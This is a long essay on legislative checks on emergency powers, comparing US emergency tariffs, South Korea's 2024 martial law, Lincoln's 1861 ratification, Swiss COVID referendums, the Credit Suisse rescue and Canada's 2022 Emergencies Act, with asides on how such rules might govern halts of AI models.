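The House's cancellation of the forced vote was probably legal. The Constitution lets each chamber make its own rules, and the 1976 Act requires a vote within three days of a committee's report "unless such House shall otherwise determine." But the forced vote exists so that members can get a vote their leaders oppose, and those leaders were able to cancel it with an ordinary majority. They also spared their own members from going on record about the tariffs, so voters lost the chance to learn where their representatives stood. The Senate voted 51–48 in April 2025 to end the Canada emergency, but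 The Washington Times (2026) reported that the measure "went nowhere" because the House had switched off its procedure for forcing a vote.

On February 10, 2026, Speaker Mike Johnson tried to extend the ban through July, but three Republicans joined every Democrat to defeat the extension. The next day the House voted 219–211 to end the Canada emergency, with six Republicans voting for the measure and one Democrat against, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The House Votes to Rein In Trump's Canada Tariffs* (2026). The Associated Press' *Trump tariffs on Canada slapped down in 219-211 bipartisan vote* (2026) called the vote a "largely symbolic" rebuke, since a veto was almost certain and the House was about 70 votes short of the two-thirds needed to override it.

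Nine days later the Supreme Court ended the tariffs. In *Learning Resources v. Trump*, six of the nine justices held that a power to "regulate" imports does not include a power to tax them. The decision rested on the wording of the 1977 law, so the justices did not have to decide whether drugs from Canada or a trade deficit amounted to an emergency. A lower court had first ruled against the tariffs in May 2025, but judges paused the rulings during the appeals (Congressional Research Service, 2026), so importers kept paying the tariffs for almost nine months.

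Congress could not use even the weakened vote under the 1976 Act against the order that took Anthropic's models offline in June 2026. Lutnick acted under the export statute, without a declared national emergency, so Congress had no emergency to terminate. Lieu and Moran's AI Kill Switch Act would not provide a vote either.

### Six hours in Seoul

Article 77 of South Korea's constitution lets the president declare martial law in a war or a comparable emergency. The president must notify the National Assembly without delay and must lift martial law if a majority of all its members demand it. The Assembly has a single chamber of 300 seats, so 151 votes are enough, and the president cannot veto the demand.

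Shortly before 10:30 p.m. on December 3, 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law in an unscheduled television address. His cabinet had met for about five minutes beforehand. The opposition controlled the Assembly, and Yoon was in a dispute with it over the budget and the opposition's repeated attempts to impeach officials. He accused the opposition of paralyzing the government and said he was protecting the country from communist forces.

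At 10:40 p.m. the opposition leader, Lee Jae Myung, livestreamed his trip to the Assembly and called on lawmakers and protesters to join him, according to Ahram Online's *24 hours of chaos*. Thai PBS World's *What unfolded on Tuesday night in Seoul* reports that Han Dong-hoon, who led Yoon's own party, called on the Assembly to annul the declaration. Martial law took effect at 11 p.m., with a decree that banned all activity by parliament and political parties. Police closed off the Assembly grounds, and some lawmakers climbed over the fences.

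Soldiers smashed a window and entered the main building at 12:24 a.m. Aides and Assembly officials piled furniture in the hallways to slow them down. The Korea Times (2024) reports that the 190 lawmakers who had made it inside voted unanimously at 1:02 to lift martial law. The soldiers began to withdraw within the hour, but Article 77 sets no deadline for complying, and Yoon did not announce that he would comply until 4:27, almost three and a half hours after the vote.

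Yoon's party boycotted a first impeachment vote on December 7, which left the Assembly five members short of the 200 it needed. A week later, 204 members voted to impeach. On April 4, 2025, the Constitutional Court voted eight to none to remove Yoon from office. In its verdict, translated in *The April 4 Impeachment Ruling*, the court found that no crisis had justified martial law, because a president who objects to bills, budgets and impeachments has ordinary means of resisting them. It also found that Yoon had failed to hold a real cabinet discussion or to notify the Assembly promptly. The court rejected his claim that he had meant only to warn the public, because he had sent troops to stop the Assembly from voting and had ordered a commander to break down the doors and "drag out all the people in there."

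The criminal courts took longer. In February 2026 a court found Yoon guilty of insurrection and sentenced him to life in prison, ruling that he had sent the troops to paralyze parliament and arrest leading politicians (Yonhap, *Special counsel again seeks death penalty for ex-President Yoon over martial law*, 2026). Prosecutors asked for the death penalty on appeal, and the appeals court is due to rule on January 26, 2027. In a separate case, a seven-year sentence became final in July for offenses that included denying cabinet members their right to deliberate before he declared martial law (Kim, *South Korea's Supreme Court upholds prison sentence for Yoon*, 2026).

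### What the rule did and what people did

The Constitutional Court found that the Assembly was able to vote quickly enough "thanks to the resistance of citizens" and the passive way soldiers and police carried out their orders. Thousands of people had gathered at the Assembly building. One lawmaker reported that some of the troops sent to seize election computers stopped at a convenience store to eat noodles because they thought their orders were illegal.

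The margin was narrow, as the Assembly had 39 votes to spare and its members voted 38 minutes after soldiers broke into the building. If the police had closed the fences more tightly, or the commanders had obeyed the order to clear the chamber, there might have been no vote, and Article 77 would not have ended martial law. Military planners had noticed this weakness by 2017, when they wrote a secret plan for martial law that included arresting lawmakers so that the Assembly would lack the numbers to lift it.

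But Yoon and the planners would not have bothered with the Assembly if the rule had been worthless. Article 77 made it clear what had to happen that night. Lawmakers knew which building to reach and how many of them had to get there, and citizens knew whom to protect. A soldier who doubted his orders could see when martial law had lost its legal basis, and the withdrawal began within minutes of the vote.

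Under the American rule, the resolution that the 190 lawmakers passed that night would have gone to Yoon, who would have had ten days, not counting Sundays, to sign or veto it. He could have used that time to arrest the lawmakers before they could attempt an override, and the troops in the building would have had a lawful reason to stay. The crowd's courage would have achieved much less.

### When silence ends the emergency

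In both countries an emergency continues if the legislature does nothing, so the president's side gains by preventing a vote. It can use force, by sending soldiers to the chamber, or procedure, by no longer counting the days toward a required vote. If a measure instead lapsed unless the legislature approved it, preventing the vote would end the emergency, and a president who wanted more time would have to help the legislature meet.

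A proposed amendment to South Korea's constitution would have voided martial law immediately if the Assembly voted against it or failed to approve it within 48 hours (Daily Maverick, *South Korea parliament drops constitutional amendment vote tied to martial law*, 2026). The amendment needed votes from 191 of the 286 sitting members. Yoon's former party boycotted the vote on May 7, 2026, and only 178 members were present, so it failed (Son, *Constitutional amendment on martial law powers fails in South Korea*, 2026). In November, the Assembly's speaker announced that the Assembly would lead the revision of the constitution. President Lee Jae Myung again promised constitutional reform at a ceremony on the second anniversary of the martial law declaration (Ji, *Two years on, Lee vows to make another insurrection unthinkable*, 2026).

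If the new rule had been in place on December 3 and soldiers had held the chamber for two days, martial law would have ended as a result. Yoon could have ignored that too, but he would have had to defy the constitution openly. Under the existing rule, he could have claimed that the Assembly had never objected.

In the United States, the best-known bill of this kind is the ARTICLE ONE Act, which Senator Mike Lee, a Utah Republican, introduced in March 2019 during the fight over the border wall. An emergency would end after 30 days unless Congress passed a resolution approving it, and Congress would have to vote again each year to extend it. Committees in both chambers have since approved similar bills with support from both parties, but none has become law. The arrangement does not conflict with *Chadha*, because approval would be an ordinary law, signed by a president who wanted it. Under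 the bill, the 2019 border emergency would have ended in mid-March, because Congress would not have approved it.

Lee's bill largely left emergencies based on the 1977 economic powers law under the old rules, because presidents use them to maintain dozens of sanctions programs and few members of Congress want to vote on them all. But the 1977 law is also an obvious one for a president to try against a foreign AI company.

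If emergency powers lapse unless the legislature approves them, they may end while the danger continues because members cannot meet or agree. Canada's emergency law, for example, depends on a confirming vote in Parliament. If a cyberattack kept members from reaching the capital, a halt on the AI model responsible would lapse while it was still needed. A drafter might let the halt continue while the legislature physically cannot meet, up to a limit of a few weeks. In the US Senate, 41 members could also block most approvals by refusing to end debate, so a bill needs to guarantee a vote as well as set a deadline.

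A second objection is that frightened legislators will approve almost anything in the first month. Bruce Ackerman, a constitutional scholar at Yale, proposed an answer in a 2004 article on terrorism, *The Emergency Constitution*. The executive could act alone for a week, or two weeks if the legislature was in recess. A simple majority could then sustain the emergency for about two months. Further two-month renewals would need 60 percent, then 70, then 80 for every one after that. Ackerman wanted smaller minorities to be able to end the emergency as panic faded, which he expected it to do. South Africa's constitution has a milder version that requires a majority for the first extension and 60 percent for later ones.

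In a chamber of 100, 41 members could end the emergency after about two months, and 21 could end it after about six. By contrast, under the present American rule, the president and 34 senators can keep an emergency in force indefinitely.

Ackerman's rising majorities suit a terrorist attack, after which the danger often recedes. They suit AI less well, because a model that can help people build a biological weapon is just as dangerous six months later, and 21 members should not be able to put it back online by voting against renewal. Permanent restrictions on such a model belong in ordinary legislation, and the lower majorities required early on would leave time to pass it. A government could also return to the lowest majority by declaring a new emergency, as Trump issued separate declarations for separate countries in 2025. To prevent this, the rule would have to treat a second halt of the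 same model, or of a close copy, as a renewal.

### Does the law matter at all?

Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule, law professors at Chicago and Harvard, think reformers like Ackerman are working on the wrong problem. In *The Executive Unbound* (2011), they argue that legislatures and courts cannot control a modern president in a crisis. Legislators lack information and cannot act quickly, so they delegate. Judges get involved late and are aware that they know less than the executive. Statutes meant to restrain presidents, including the National Emergencies Act, have mostly failed. Posner and Vermeule think politics still restrains presidents in the way lawyers believe the constitution does. Presidents need public support and want their party to win elections, and people will not follow a leader they distrust.

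The border emergency fits this account almost perfectly, since it survived two votes of Congress and was ended by an election. The COVID-19 resolution also fits, because Biden signed it when so many members of his own party supported it. So does the stopped calendar, since a majority of the House set aside a procedure designed to bind the House once it became inconvenient.

*Learning Resources* is harder for Posner and Vermeule to explain. Six justices, three of them appointed by Republican presidents, struck down tariffs that were President Trump's signature economic policy. Posner and Vermeule could reply that nobody was frightened by a trade deficit, that the tariffs had been in place for about a year, and that polls and nervous Republicans had already weakened Trump's position. These are reasonable points, but the tariffs stayed in place despite public discontent until the Court ruled.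 Trump turned the same day to a much more restrictive 1974 trade law to keep pursuing the policy. That law caps such tariffs at 15 percent and ends them after 150 days unless Congress extends them.

People in Seoul resisted within minutes, and their resistance was the main reason martial law ended. But they were defending a specific legal procedure, which a majority of a single chamber could complete before dawn. Posner and Vermeule are right that a rule is useless if nobody will fight for it, but they give too little weight to how much the rule determines what its defenders must achieve. South Koreans had to get 151 members into a room, while Americans who opposed the border emergency needed two-thirds of both chambers because a clear majority of each was not enough.

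The political check also depends on people seeing what the government does. South Koreans saw helicopters landing at their parliament, and American importers saw the tariffs on their bills. But when Lutnick took Fable 5 offline, the government kept its evaluation secret. Voters who cannot tell whether an AI halt is justified are unlikely to punish a government for prolonging it. If the halt expires unless the legislature votes to extend it, a government that wants to prolong it has to justify it to legislators.

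## Approval after the act: Lincoln in 1861 and Switzerland since 2020

A vote on extending an emergency measure decides how long it lasts, but not whether the official had the right to start it. To settle that, a government can ask for ratification. President Abraham Lincoln did so in July 1861, after fighting the first months of the American Civil War without Congress. Switzerland lets its citizens reject urgent laws that are already in force, and they voted on COVID-19 laws three times. But the rescue of the bank Credit Suisse went ahead even though the lower house of the Swiss parliament refused to approve it in April 2023.

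### Eighty days without Congress

On April 12, 1861, Confederate forces fired on Fort Sumter in South Carolina, and its federal garrison surrendered the next day. Congress was not due to meet until December, as the Library of Congress explains in *Lincoln's Message to Congress*. On April 15 Lincoln called up 75,000 militia and summoned Congress to a special session, but he set it for July 4, eighty days away. Some states had not yet elected their representatives, and for several days in April riots and burned bridges cut Washington off from the North. The late date also left Lincoln free to act alone for most of the spring.

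A 1795 law allowed Lincoln to call out the militia, but his later steps had a weaker legal basis. He ordered a naval blockade of Southern ports, which is normally an act of war, but only Congress can declare war. On May 3 he called for about 42,000 volunteers to serve three years and added about 40,000 men to the regular army and navy, although the Constitution gives Congress the power to raise armies. He had the Treasury advance $2 million to three private citizens in New York for military supplies because he suspected that some government officials were disloyal. He also let the army suspend habeas corpus, the procedure by which a judge can make a jailer justify holding a prisoner.

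The Constitution allows the suspension of habeas corpus in a rebellion but does not say who may order it. The website Teaching American History, in its introduction to Lincoln's *Message to Congress*, calls the suspension perhaps the most controversial of his acts. In late May soldiers arrested John Merryman, a Maryland man accused of helping to burn railway bridges. Chief Justice Roger Taney ruled that only Congress could suspend the writ, but the army kept Merryman locked up and Lincoln did not back down.

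In his *July 4th Message to Congress*, Lincoln considered the militia call and the blockade strictly legal. He was less sure about the increases in the army and navy, which he had ordered, "whether strictly legal or not," because the public seemed to demand them and the country needed them, and he trusted Congress to ratify them. He believed that everything he had done was within Congress's power to authorize. He did not ask Congress to ratify his suspension of habeas corpus. He argued that the framers could not have intended the country to wait for Congress in a sudden emergency, and he left it to members to decide whether to legislate. He also asked for at least 400,000 men and $400 million.

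Senator Henry Wilson of Massachusetts proposed approving the whole list, including the suspension of habeas corpus, but his resolution never reached a final vote. Several members were willing to fund the war but not to call the suspension lawful. On August 6, the last day of the session, a narrower approval became law as part of an act raising soldiers' pay. It made Lincoln's orders "respecting the army and navy" and those calling out militia and volunteers as valid as if Congress had authorized them in advance, but it did not mention habeas corpus.

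Lincoln's May orders promised volunteers a $100 bounty, which he had no clear authority to offer. The Supreme Court later held, in a case reported by Justia, that a private who had enlisted on July 15, 1861, was entitled to the money because Congress had ratified the promise.

Congress did not deal with the arrests until March 1863. The Habeas Corpus Act stated that the president "is authorized" to suspend the writ during the rebellion. Both members who thought Lincoln had always had this power and members who thought they were granting it could vote for those words. The Act also required officials to give judges lists of certain prisoners, and to free those whom a grand jury had not indicted. Under section 4, reprinted in *Union Letters, Orders, Reports*, a presidential order was a defense in any court against a lawsuit or prosecution over a search, seizure or imprisonment.

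### What the Prize Cases decided

A week later the U.S. Supreme Court ruled on the blockade in the *Prize Cases* (1863). Owners from Virginia, Britain and Mexico wanted the return of ships and cargoes that the navy had captured between May and July 1861, before Congress approved anything. They lost five to four.

Justice Robert Grier's main argument was that a civil war is a fact that nobody has to declare, and that a president faced with one must resist without waiting for Congress. He relied on the August approval only as a fallback. In the passage reprinted in Chest of Books' *Civil Wars Continued*, he held that if Lincoln had needed approval, which Grier did not admit, Congress had cured the defect. He cited a Latin maxim meaning that ratification reaches back in time and counts as a prior command.

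The four dissenters thought that only Congress could turn a rebellion into a war in the legal sense, with its consequences for private property, and that Congress had not done so until July 13. They therefore considered the captures unlawful when the navy made them. According to Wiki Law School's *Prize Cases*, the dissent also rejected the later ratification as retroactive punishment. Grier replied that such an objection might carry weight in a criminal trial but not in a court applying the law of nations.

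The case is therefore weaker support for ratification than its reputation suggests, because the majority would have reached the same result without the August act. The Court also decided it during a war that the government might have lost. Teaching American History's *The Prize Cases* notes that all five justices in the majority ruled against the wartime administration in *Milligan* in 1866, after the war had ended and Lincoln had died. They held that the army could not try civilians where ordinary courts were open.

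### Breaking the law and admitting it

Lincoln's defense of his military orders had a long history. In *Two Treatises of Government* (1689), the English philosopher John Locke described "prerogative" as the power to act for the public good without the law's permission, and sometimes against it. Locke thought every government needed some of this power because legislatures are slow, are not always in session and cannot foresee everything. In his example, an official may have to pull down an innocent man's house to stop a fire from spreading along the street, even though the law protects the house.

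Locke offered much less guidance on what to do when people think the official was wrong. They can judge whether he used the power for their good, but if he refuses to give way, no judge on earth can settle the dispute. They can then only "appeal to heaven," by which Locke meant armed resistance, and that would not help a shipowner get his cargo back.

Two centuries later, the English constitutional lawyer A. V. Dicey described a more practical arrangement. In *Introduction to the Study of the Law of the Constitution* (1885), he accepted that ministers and soldiers may have to break the law during an invasion or a riot. They remain liable for what they did until Parliament passes an act of indemnity, which Dicey called the legalization of illegality. He thought this restrained officials better than a broad grant of power, because nobody could be sure that Parliament would pass the act or how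 much it would cover. During the Irish rebellion of 1798, a sheriff had a French teacher flogged on flimsy suspicion. A jury awarded the teacher £500 even though an indemnity act was already in force.

Section 4 of the Habeas Corpus Act was an act of indemnity, but it removed the uncertainty that Dicey valued. It protected anyone following a presidential order issued "at any time" during the rebellion, so it covered future arrests as well as past ones. An officer who jailed a newspaper editor on such an order in 1864 was already protected and did not need Congress to indemnify him afterward.

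Oren Gross, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, revived the idea after the attacks of September 11, 2001. His article *Chaos and Rules* (2003) proposes the extra-legal measures model. An official who believes that only an unlawful act can avert a disaster may commit it, but must then admit publicly what he did and why. The public can then prosecute him, sue him or vote him out, or it can pardon him, refuse to convict him or pass an act of indemnity. He does not know in advance how the public will respond, so he has reason to break the law only when he is sure he must.

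Gross mainly wants to protect the law from lawyers who stretch a statute or a constitution to cover an emergency, because the stretched reading remains available in quieter times. The *Prize Cases* support his argument, since Justice Department lawyers cited Grier's opinion in September 2001 to argue that President George W. Bush could use force without permission from Congress. Nobody could have cited Lincoln's admission about the army this way, because an official who concedes he may have broken the law sets no precedent that the act was legal.

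The legal philosopher David Dyzenhaus objects that this places power outside the law when people most need legal protection. In *The Constitution of Law* (2006) he argues that a government is bound by the rule of law all the time or not really bound at all. Dyzenhaus thinks an official who may set the law aside whenever he judges it necessary closely resembles the sovereign described by Carl Schmitt, a German jurist and later Nazi party member who held that sovereign power belongs to whoever decides on the exception. A frightened public is also a poor judge, especially if the people in prison belong to an unpopular minority. Dyzenhaus would rather have legislatures and courts invent procedures that keep emergency decisions under legal control, such as special tribunals that can examine secret evidence.

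Gross replies that his official gains no legal power. The act stays unlawful, and the official may go to prison for it, whereas Schmitt's sovereign answers to nobody. Gross also thinks that Dyzenhaus's alternative can do more harm to the law, because judges who insist on a legal answer to every emergency tend to approve what the government wants and call it lawful.

Both have a point, but Gross's reply does not solve the incentive problem in his model. An official who claims a doubtful legal basis usually risks much less than one who admits breaking the law. Even Lincoln admitted possible illegality only where he expected Congress to agree with him. He could not count on that for the arrests, so he argued that they had obeyed the Constitution. Howard Lutnick did not admit to breaking any law in June 2026 either. Gross's model works only if officials confess, so someone has to give them an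 incentive to do it.

### Testing 1861 like a contract

Grier's Latin maxim came from private law, which has fairly exact rules for approving an act afterwards. Suppose an assistant with no authority to buy anything orders a van in her employer's name. The employer can reject the deal or adopt it, and if he adopts it, the law treats her as if she had been authorized all along. Under American agency law, the adoption is valid only if the employer knew the important facts, chose freely and had the power to authorize the purchase in the first place. Adoption also comes too late if it would be unfair to outsiders whose position has changed in the meantime.

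Members of Congress knew most of the facts in August 1861. Lincoln had published his proclamations, and newspapers had reported the arrests. But he did not tell Congress about the $2 million until May 1862, after the House had censured his former war secretary, Simon Cameron, over military purchasing. Members therefore could not have knowingly approved the payment in August 1861, even if the act's wording covered it.

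It is harder to judge how free members of Congress were to refuse. The Union had lost its first big battle, at Bull Run, on July 21, and a refusal would have cast doubt on the enlistment of men already in the field. Most Southern members had left. Anyone who opposed the approval in the final bill also had to vote against a raise for soldiers. Still, members left out the most disputed item on the list, which suggests they did not feel bound to accept everything. The omission left officers who had made arrests exposed to lawsuits for another nineteen months.

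Lincoln was right that Congress had the power to authorize his enlargement of the army and navy in April. Congress could also have suspended habeas corpus, even on Taney's view. The shipowners had a better complaint. Congress could have ordered a blockade in advance, but they had lost their property months before it ratified Lincoln's, and courts applying agency law are wary of ratification at the expense of outsiders. The dissenters in the *Prize Cases* took a similar view. A ratification can also fail because it comes too late. In a case the Supreme Court decided in 1994, the Federal Election Commission had filed an appeal that only the Solicitor General could authorize. He approved it after the deadline for appealing had passed, so the Court dismissed the case.

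By these standards, Congress properly ratified the larger army and navy. Its ratification of the captures was more doubtful, and it did not ratify the arrests at all in 1861. The comparison with private law is limited because the employer who adopts the purchase pays for the van himself, while much of the harm from a ratified emergency act falls on people like Merryman, who had no say in it.

### Three votes on a law already in force

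Swiss law has a regular procedure for approving urgent laws after they take effect. Parliament normally waits 100 days after passing a law, during which opponents can demand a popular vote by collecting 50,000 signatures. Under Article 165 of the constitution, a majority of all members in each chamber can declare a law urgent and put it into force immediately, but only for a limited time. Opponents can still demand a vote, and if they collect enough signatures, the law lapses one year after Parliament passed it unless voters have approved it by then. Parliament may not use the urgent procedure to renew a law that voters rejected.

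The Federal Council, Switzerland's seven-member government, fought the first wave of COVID-19 with ordinances based on the constitution and the law on epidemics. Those based directly on the constitution expire after six months unless the government has sent Parliament a bill to replace them. Parliament passed the COVID-19 Act on September 25, 2020, and it took effect the next day. Opponents gathered enough signatures for a referendum on the Act and later for referendums on two amendments. The Federal Statistical Office publishes the official result of the first vote, and the Federal Council's 2024 report on urgent laws, *Referenden zu dringlich erklärten Bundesgesetzen und Verhältnis zum Erneuerungsverbot*, gives the percentages for all three.

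| Date | Subject | Yes | Turnout | What a "no" would have done |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 13, 2021 | The Act of September 2020 | 60.2% | 59.6% | Ended the Act on September 25, 2021 |
| November 28, 2021 | Changes made in March 2021 | 62.0% | 65.7% | Ended those changes on March 19, 2022 |
| June 18, 2023 | Extension passed in December 2022 | 61.9% | 42.5% | Ended the extended rules in mid-December 2023 |

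A "no" in these votes would have changed the law. The Swiss government's *Amendment of 19 March 2021 to the COVID-19 Act* describes changes that widened financial aid and created the legal basis for the COVID certificate, which people needed to enter certain events. According to easyvote, a voter-information service for young people, a "no" in November 2021 would have ended the certificate's legal basis in March 2022 but left the rest of the Act in force. Less was at stake in the 2023 vote. The Swiss government's *COVID-19 Act* lists the rules that a "no" would have ended, including permission to import unapproved medicines for severe cases and rules for a tracing app that the authorities had already switched off.

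Voters' knowledge of the facts was a weaker point in June 2021. They were voting on the text of September 2020, but Parliament had amended it twice since then. The Federal Chancellery told them in *Covid-19-Gesetz* (2021) that a "no" would bring down the amendments too, because they could not exist without the original. This was less certain than it sounded. In its 2024 report, the Federal Council said that all the amendments might fall, all might survive, or only those that did not depend on the original might survive. Many voters were also judging the Covid certificate, which was not in the text they were voting on.

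Voters also had to accept or reject the Act as a whole. The campaign against it mostly opposed the health measures and government by emergency rules, and few people minded the aid to struggling businesses, but a vote against the Act put that aid at risk too. Congress had created a similar problem in 1861 by tying its approval of Lincoln's orders to soldiers' pay. To avoid the problem, a Swiss member of parliament proposed moving the business aid into a separate law. The Federal Council now favors splitting urgent matters into several laws, which would let voters reject one without endangering the others.

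The votes also came late and covered only part of what the government had done. Nobody voted on the closures of spring 2020, which were imposed under other laws and had ended long before the votes. The legal scholars Schmid and Herzog stress that the government itself described the COVID-19 Act as authorizing it to continue measures it had already taken. Voters were asked to approve a delegation of power more than the measures themselves. Still, few countries offered their citizens anything comparable. In Britain, the government often put lockdown rules to Parliament for approval only after they had taken effect, and never put them to voters.

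### A refusal that changed nothing

In March 2023 depositors were pulling their money out of Credit Suisse, Switzerland's second-largest bank. On Thursday, March 16, it obtained about 48 billion Swiss francs in emergency loans from the Swiss National Bank, according to the Federal Administrative Court's judgment (Bundesverwaltungsgericht, 2025). The Federal Council issued an emergency ordinance the same day, and by Sunday evening it had arranged for UBS, the larger bank, to take over Credit Suisse. The state guaranteed up to 100 billion francs in further central bank loans to Credit Suisse and promised to cover up to 9 billion francs of UBS's losses.

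Swiss budget law lets the government make such commitments before Parliament approves them if the Finance Delegation, a committee of six with three members from each chamber, agrees. The delegation met that Sunday and found that the guarantees passed its usual tests of legality, necessity, unpredictability and urgency. The Finance Delegation (2023) added that the government must still submit them to Parliament "for subsequent approval."

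Parliament met about three weeks later. The upper house approved the guarantees, but the lower house, the National Council, rejected them twice. An unusual alliance of left and right won by 102 votes to 71 (Associated Press, 2023). DW quoted the finance ministry as saying that the vote had "no impact on the takeover" because the Finance Delegation had already given binding approval on Parliament's behalf.

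The Federal Council (2023) defended this position by arguing that UBS and the central bank would not have relied on the guarantees if Parliament could cancel them three weeks later, and that without the guarantees there would have been no takeover. It also pointed out that Parliament had revised the procedure in 2010 with the need to act in a crisis in mind. These are good reasons to make the guarantees binding on day one, but they do not explain why the law should then require a vote called "approval." In substance, six of Parliament's 246 members had authorized the rescue in advance, and the rest could only comment.

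The rejection is also weak evidence of what the National Council wanted. Members understood that a "no" would have no legal effect, so they could punish the bankers and the government without endangering deposits. If the vote could have undone the takeover, some of the 102 would probably have voted yes. The government promised to give Parliament's view "the fullest consideration." UBS gave up the guarantees that August, before they had cost taxpayers anything. Parliament also set up a commission of inquiry, the PUK, which had held 45 meetings by the end of 2024.

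The courts have had more effect, though the outcome is not yet final. As part of the rescue, the financial regulator, FINMA, ordered Credit Suisse to write off bonds with a face value of about 16.5 billion francs. These "AT1" bonds were designed to absorb losses if the bank got into serious trouble. The Federal Council had added a clause to its emergency ordinance that same day to support the order. About 3,000 bondholders appealed.

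The Federal Administrative Court revoked FINMA's order on October 1, 2025. It found that the bonds' own conditions for a write-off had not been met, because Credit Suisse still had enough capital and the state's help had supplied only cash (Federal Administrative Court, *Press release regarding judgment B-2334/2023*, 2025). Taking the bondholders' property therefore required a clear basis in law. The court considered the banking statute too vague and the new clause unconstitutional. It did not decide whether the bondholders should get their money back.

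FINMA (2025) announced that it would appeal to the Federal Supreme Court. In March 2026 the court refused to let three investors see confidential exchanges between FINMA and UBS, according to Bloomberg Law's *Credit Suisse AT1 Holders Lose Bid to See Confidential Files* (2026). Bilanz's *Bundesgericht stützt Streichung der CS-Boni* (2026) reported that the case was still pending in late October.

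The Supreme Court's other rulings on the rescue have favored the government. On October 7, 2025, it dismissed a shareholder's claim for 140,783 francs in damages (Bundesgericht, *Klage gegen Eidgenossenschaft abgewiesen*, 2025). In its written reasons, the court accepted that the conditions for using emergency law existed in March 2023, according to Bilanz's *Bundesgericht stützt Bundesrat bei CS-Notrecht* (2026). In October 2026 it also upheld the cancellation of bonuses for senior Credit Suisse managers, reversing the Administrative Court, as finews reported in *Bonuses for Former CS Executives Were Rightly Cut* (2026).

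Neither ruling decides the bond case. A government can face a real emergency and still lack the power to take a particular group's property. The bonus dispute was about how to read a law that Parliament had passed, whereas the Federal Council wrote the bond clause itself on the day FINMA used it. If the bondholders win, a court will have changed more of the rescue than Parliament did, even though the law required Parliament's approval and the court could never have authorized the rescue.

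### What a "no" has to do

An approval vote is a ratification only if a refusal changes something. The Swiss referendums pass this test because a "no" would have ended the rules on a known date and barred Parliament from passing them again as urgent law. The 1861 vote in Congress passes in part, because withholding approval left officers open to lawsuits but did not free their prisoners. The Credit Suisse vote fails because a refusal could not change anything, even if members debated it sincerely.

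If a refusal has real effect, the more damage it would do, the less free members are to choose it. If rejecting the guarantees had meant a run on the banks the next morning, the National Council would have been voting under a threat. Article 165 deals with this by delaying the effect of a "no". After a "no" in June 2021, the COVID-19 Act would have stayed in force for more than three months, long enough for the government to wind down its programs and for Parliament to start moving the popular parts into ordinary law.

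The same device would suit a halt on an AI model. If parliament refuses to approve a minister's order suspending a model, the law could end the halt ten days after the vote and forbid the minister to issue the order again on the same evidence. Hospitals would have time to patch their software, and members could vote no without feeling responsible for an attack that night. Ten days might be too short for some dangers, in which case the minister could ask for a new law.

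A delay does not help once the measure is irreversible, as it was with the guarantees and would be if a minister had ordered a developer to destroy a model's weights. A refusal can then affect only what happens afterwards. Parliament could decide in advance that a refusal entitles the developer to compensation or strips the officials involved of their immunity from lawsuits. Either rule would give members something to decide and give the minister a reason to hesitate before acting. Compensation is probably the safer choice, since an official who fears personal ruin may fail to act when the danger is real.

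## Canada in 2022: one emergency judged by Parliament, an inquiry and the courts

Canada already has an emergency law under which a "no" vote in Parliament ends the measure and people who suffer losses can claim compensation. The government must also hold an inquiry each time it uses the law. It has used the law once, for nine days in February 2022, against protesters who had filled the center of Ottawa with trucks. The House of Commons approved the emergency declaration, and the judge who led the inquiry agreed that the situation was serious enough to justify it. Two courts have since found the declaration unlawful, and the Supreme Court has agreed to hear the government's appeal.

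### A replacement for the War Measures Act

Under Canada's War Measures Act, the cabinet could take emergency powers by issuing a proclamation, which counted as "conclusive evidence" of war, invasion or insurrection. That left judges with almost nothing to review. The government used the Act in 1970 after separatists in Quebec kidnapped two officials. This drew heavy criticism, and Parliament replaced the Act in 1988.

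Canada's *Emergencies Act* (1988) creates triggered powers for four kinds of emergency. The kind declared in 2022, a "public order emergency," has a two-part threshold. There must be a threat to the security of Canada, as defined in the statute governing the Canadian Security Intelligence Service (CSIS), the domestic intelligence agency. The threat must also amount to a national emergency. Under the part of the definition at issue in 2022, a national emergency is an urgent, temporary situation that seriously endangers people's lives, health or safety, exceeds what a province can handle, and "cannot be effectively dealt with under any other law of Canada."

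The cabinet must believe "on reasonable grounds" that such an emergency exists. The original bill required only that the cabinet be "of the opinion" that one existed. Perrin Beatty, the minister responsible for the bill, told a committee that the stricter wording would let people challenge a declaration in court.

A declaration takes effect immediately, and several checks follow:

- Ministers must put a motion to confirm it before each House of Parliament, with their reasons, within seven sitting days. If either House votes no, the declaration ends that day.
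- Twenty MPs or ten senators can force a separate vote on ending it.
- It expires after 30 days unless the cabinet extends it, and each extension needs a new motion to confirm.
- A committee of both Houses reviews how officials use the powers.
- Within 60 days of the end, the government must start a public inquiry. The report is due in Parliament within 360 days of the end.

A single House can therefore stop a Canadian emergency by simple majority, whereas the US Congress needs both chambers and usually two-thirds of each. But the Act sets no deadline for finishing the confirmation debate, so if a House never reaches a vote, the declaration stays in force until the thirtieth day.

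### Nine days in February

The "Freedom Convoy" reached Ottawa on January 28, 2022, to protest pandemic restrictions, including a vaccination rule for truckers crossing the border. Its organizers said they would stay until governments lifted every COVID-19 mandate. Residents endured honking, exhaust fumes and harassment, and on February 2 the city's police chief said there might not be "a policing solution." Other protesters blocked border crossings, including the busiest, the Ambassador Bridge to Detroit.

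Prime Minister Justin Trudeau's government declared a public order emergency on February 14. By then, police had reopened the Ambassador Bridge using ordinary powers and a court injunction. The same day, federal police arrested eleven people connected with the blockade at Coutts, Alberta, and seized 14 firearms. Prosecutors charged four of the eleven with conspiracy to commit murder. About 500 trucks and other vehicles were still in downtown Ottawa.

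The emergency regulations banned gatherings likely to breach the peace, for example by seriously disrupting trade. They also banned traveling to such a gathering or giving money to support one, and let police compel tow-truck operators to help. A separate order required banks to freeze the accounts of anyone taking part, directly or indirectly, and to pass information to the police without a warrant. Police gave the banks details of about 57 people and organizations, and the banks froze about 257 accounts. Between February 17 and 21, police in Ottawa arrested 196 people and removed 115 vehicles.

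The Commons confirmed the declaration on February 21 by 185 votes to 151. The government put the motion to the Senate the next day but revoked the declaration on February 23, before senators had voted. Parliament set up its review committee on March 3, too late to supervise the powers while they were in use.

The Commons vote was a real ratification in one respect, because a "no" would have ended the account freezes that day. A "no" would also have done little damage, since police had largely cleared the streets by then, though Trudeau had hinted that he would treat a defeat as a loss of confidence in his government. The vote's weakness was that MPs had the government's written explanation but did not know that CSIS had found no threat to the security of Canada, or that the head of the federal police thought officers had not yet exhausted their existing powers. Both facts came out at the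 inquiry months later.

### One inquiry and two courts

| Who judged | When | Was the threshold met? |
|---|---|---|
| House of Commons | February 21, 2022 | Voted to confirm |
| Public inquiry | February 17, 2023 | Yes, with reluctance |
| Federal Court | January 2024 | No |
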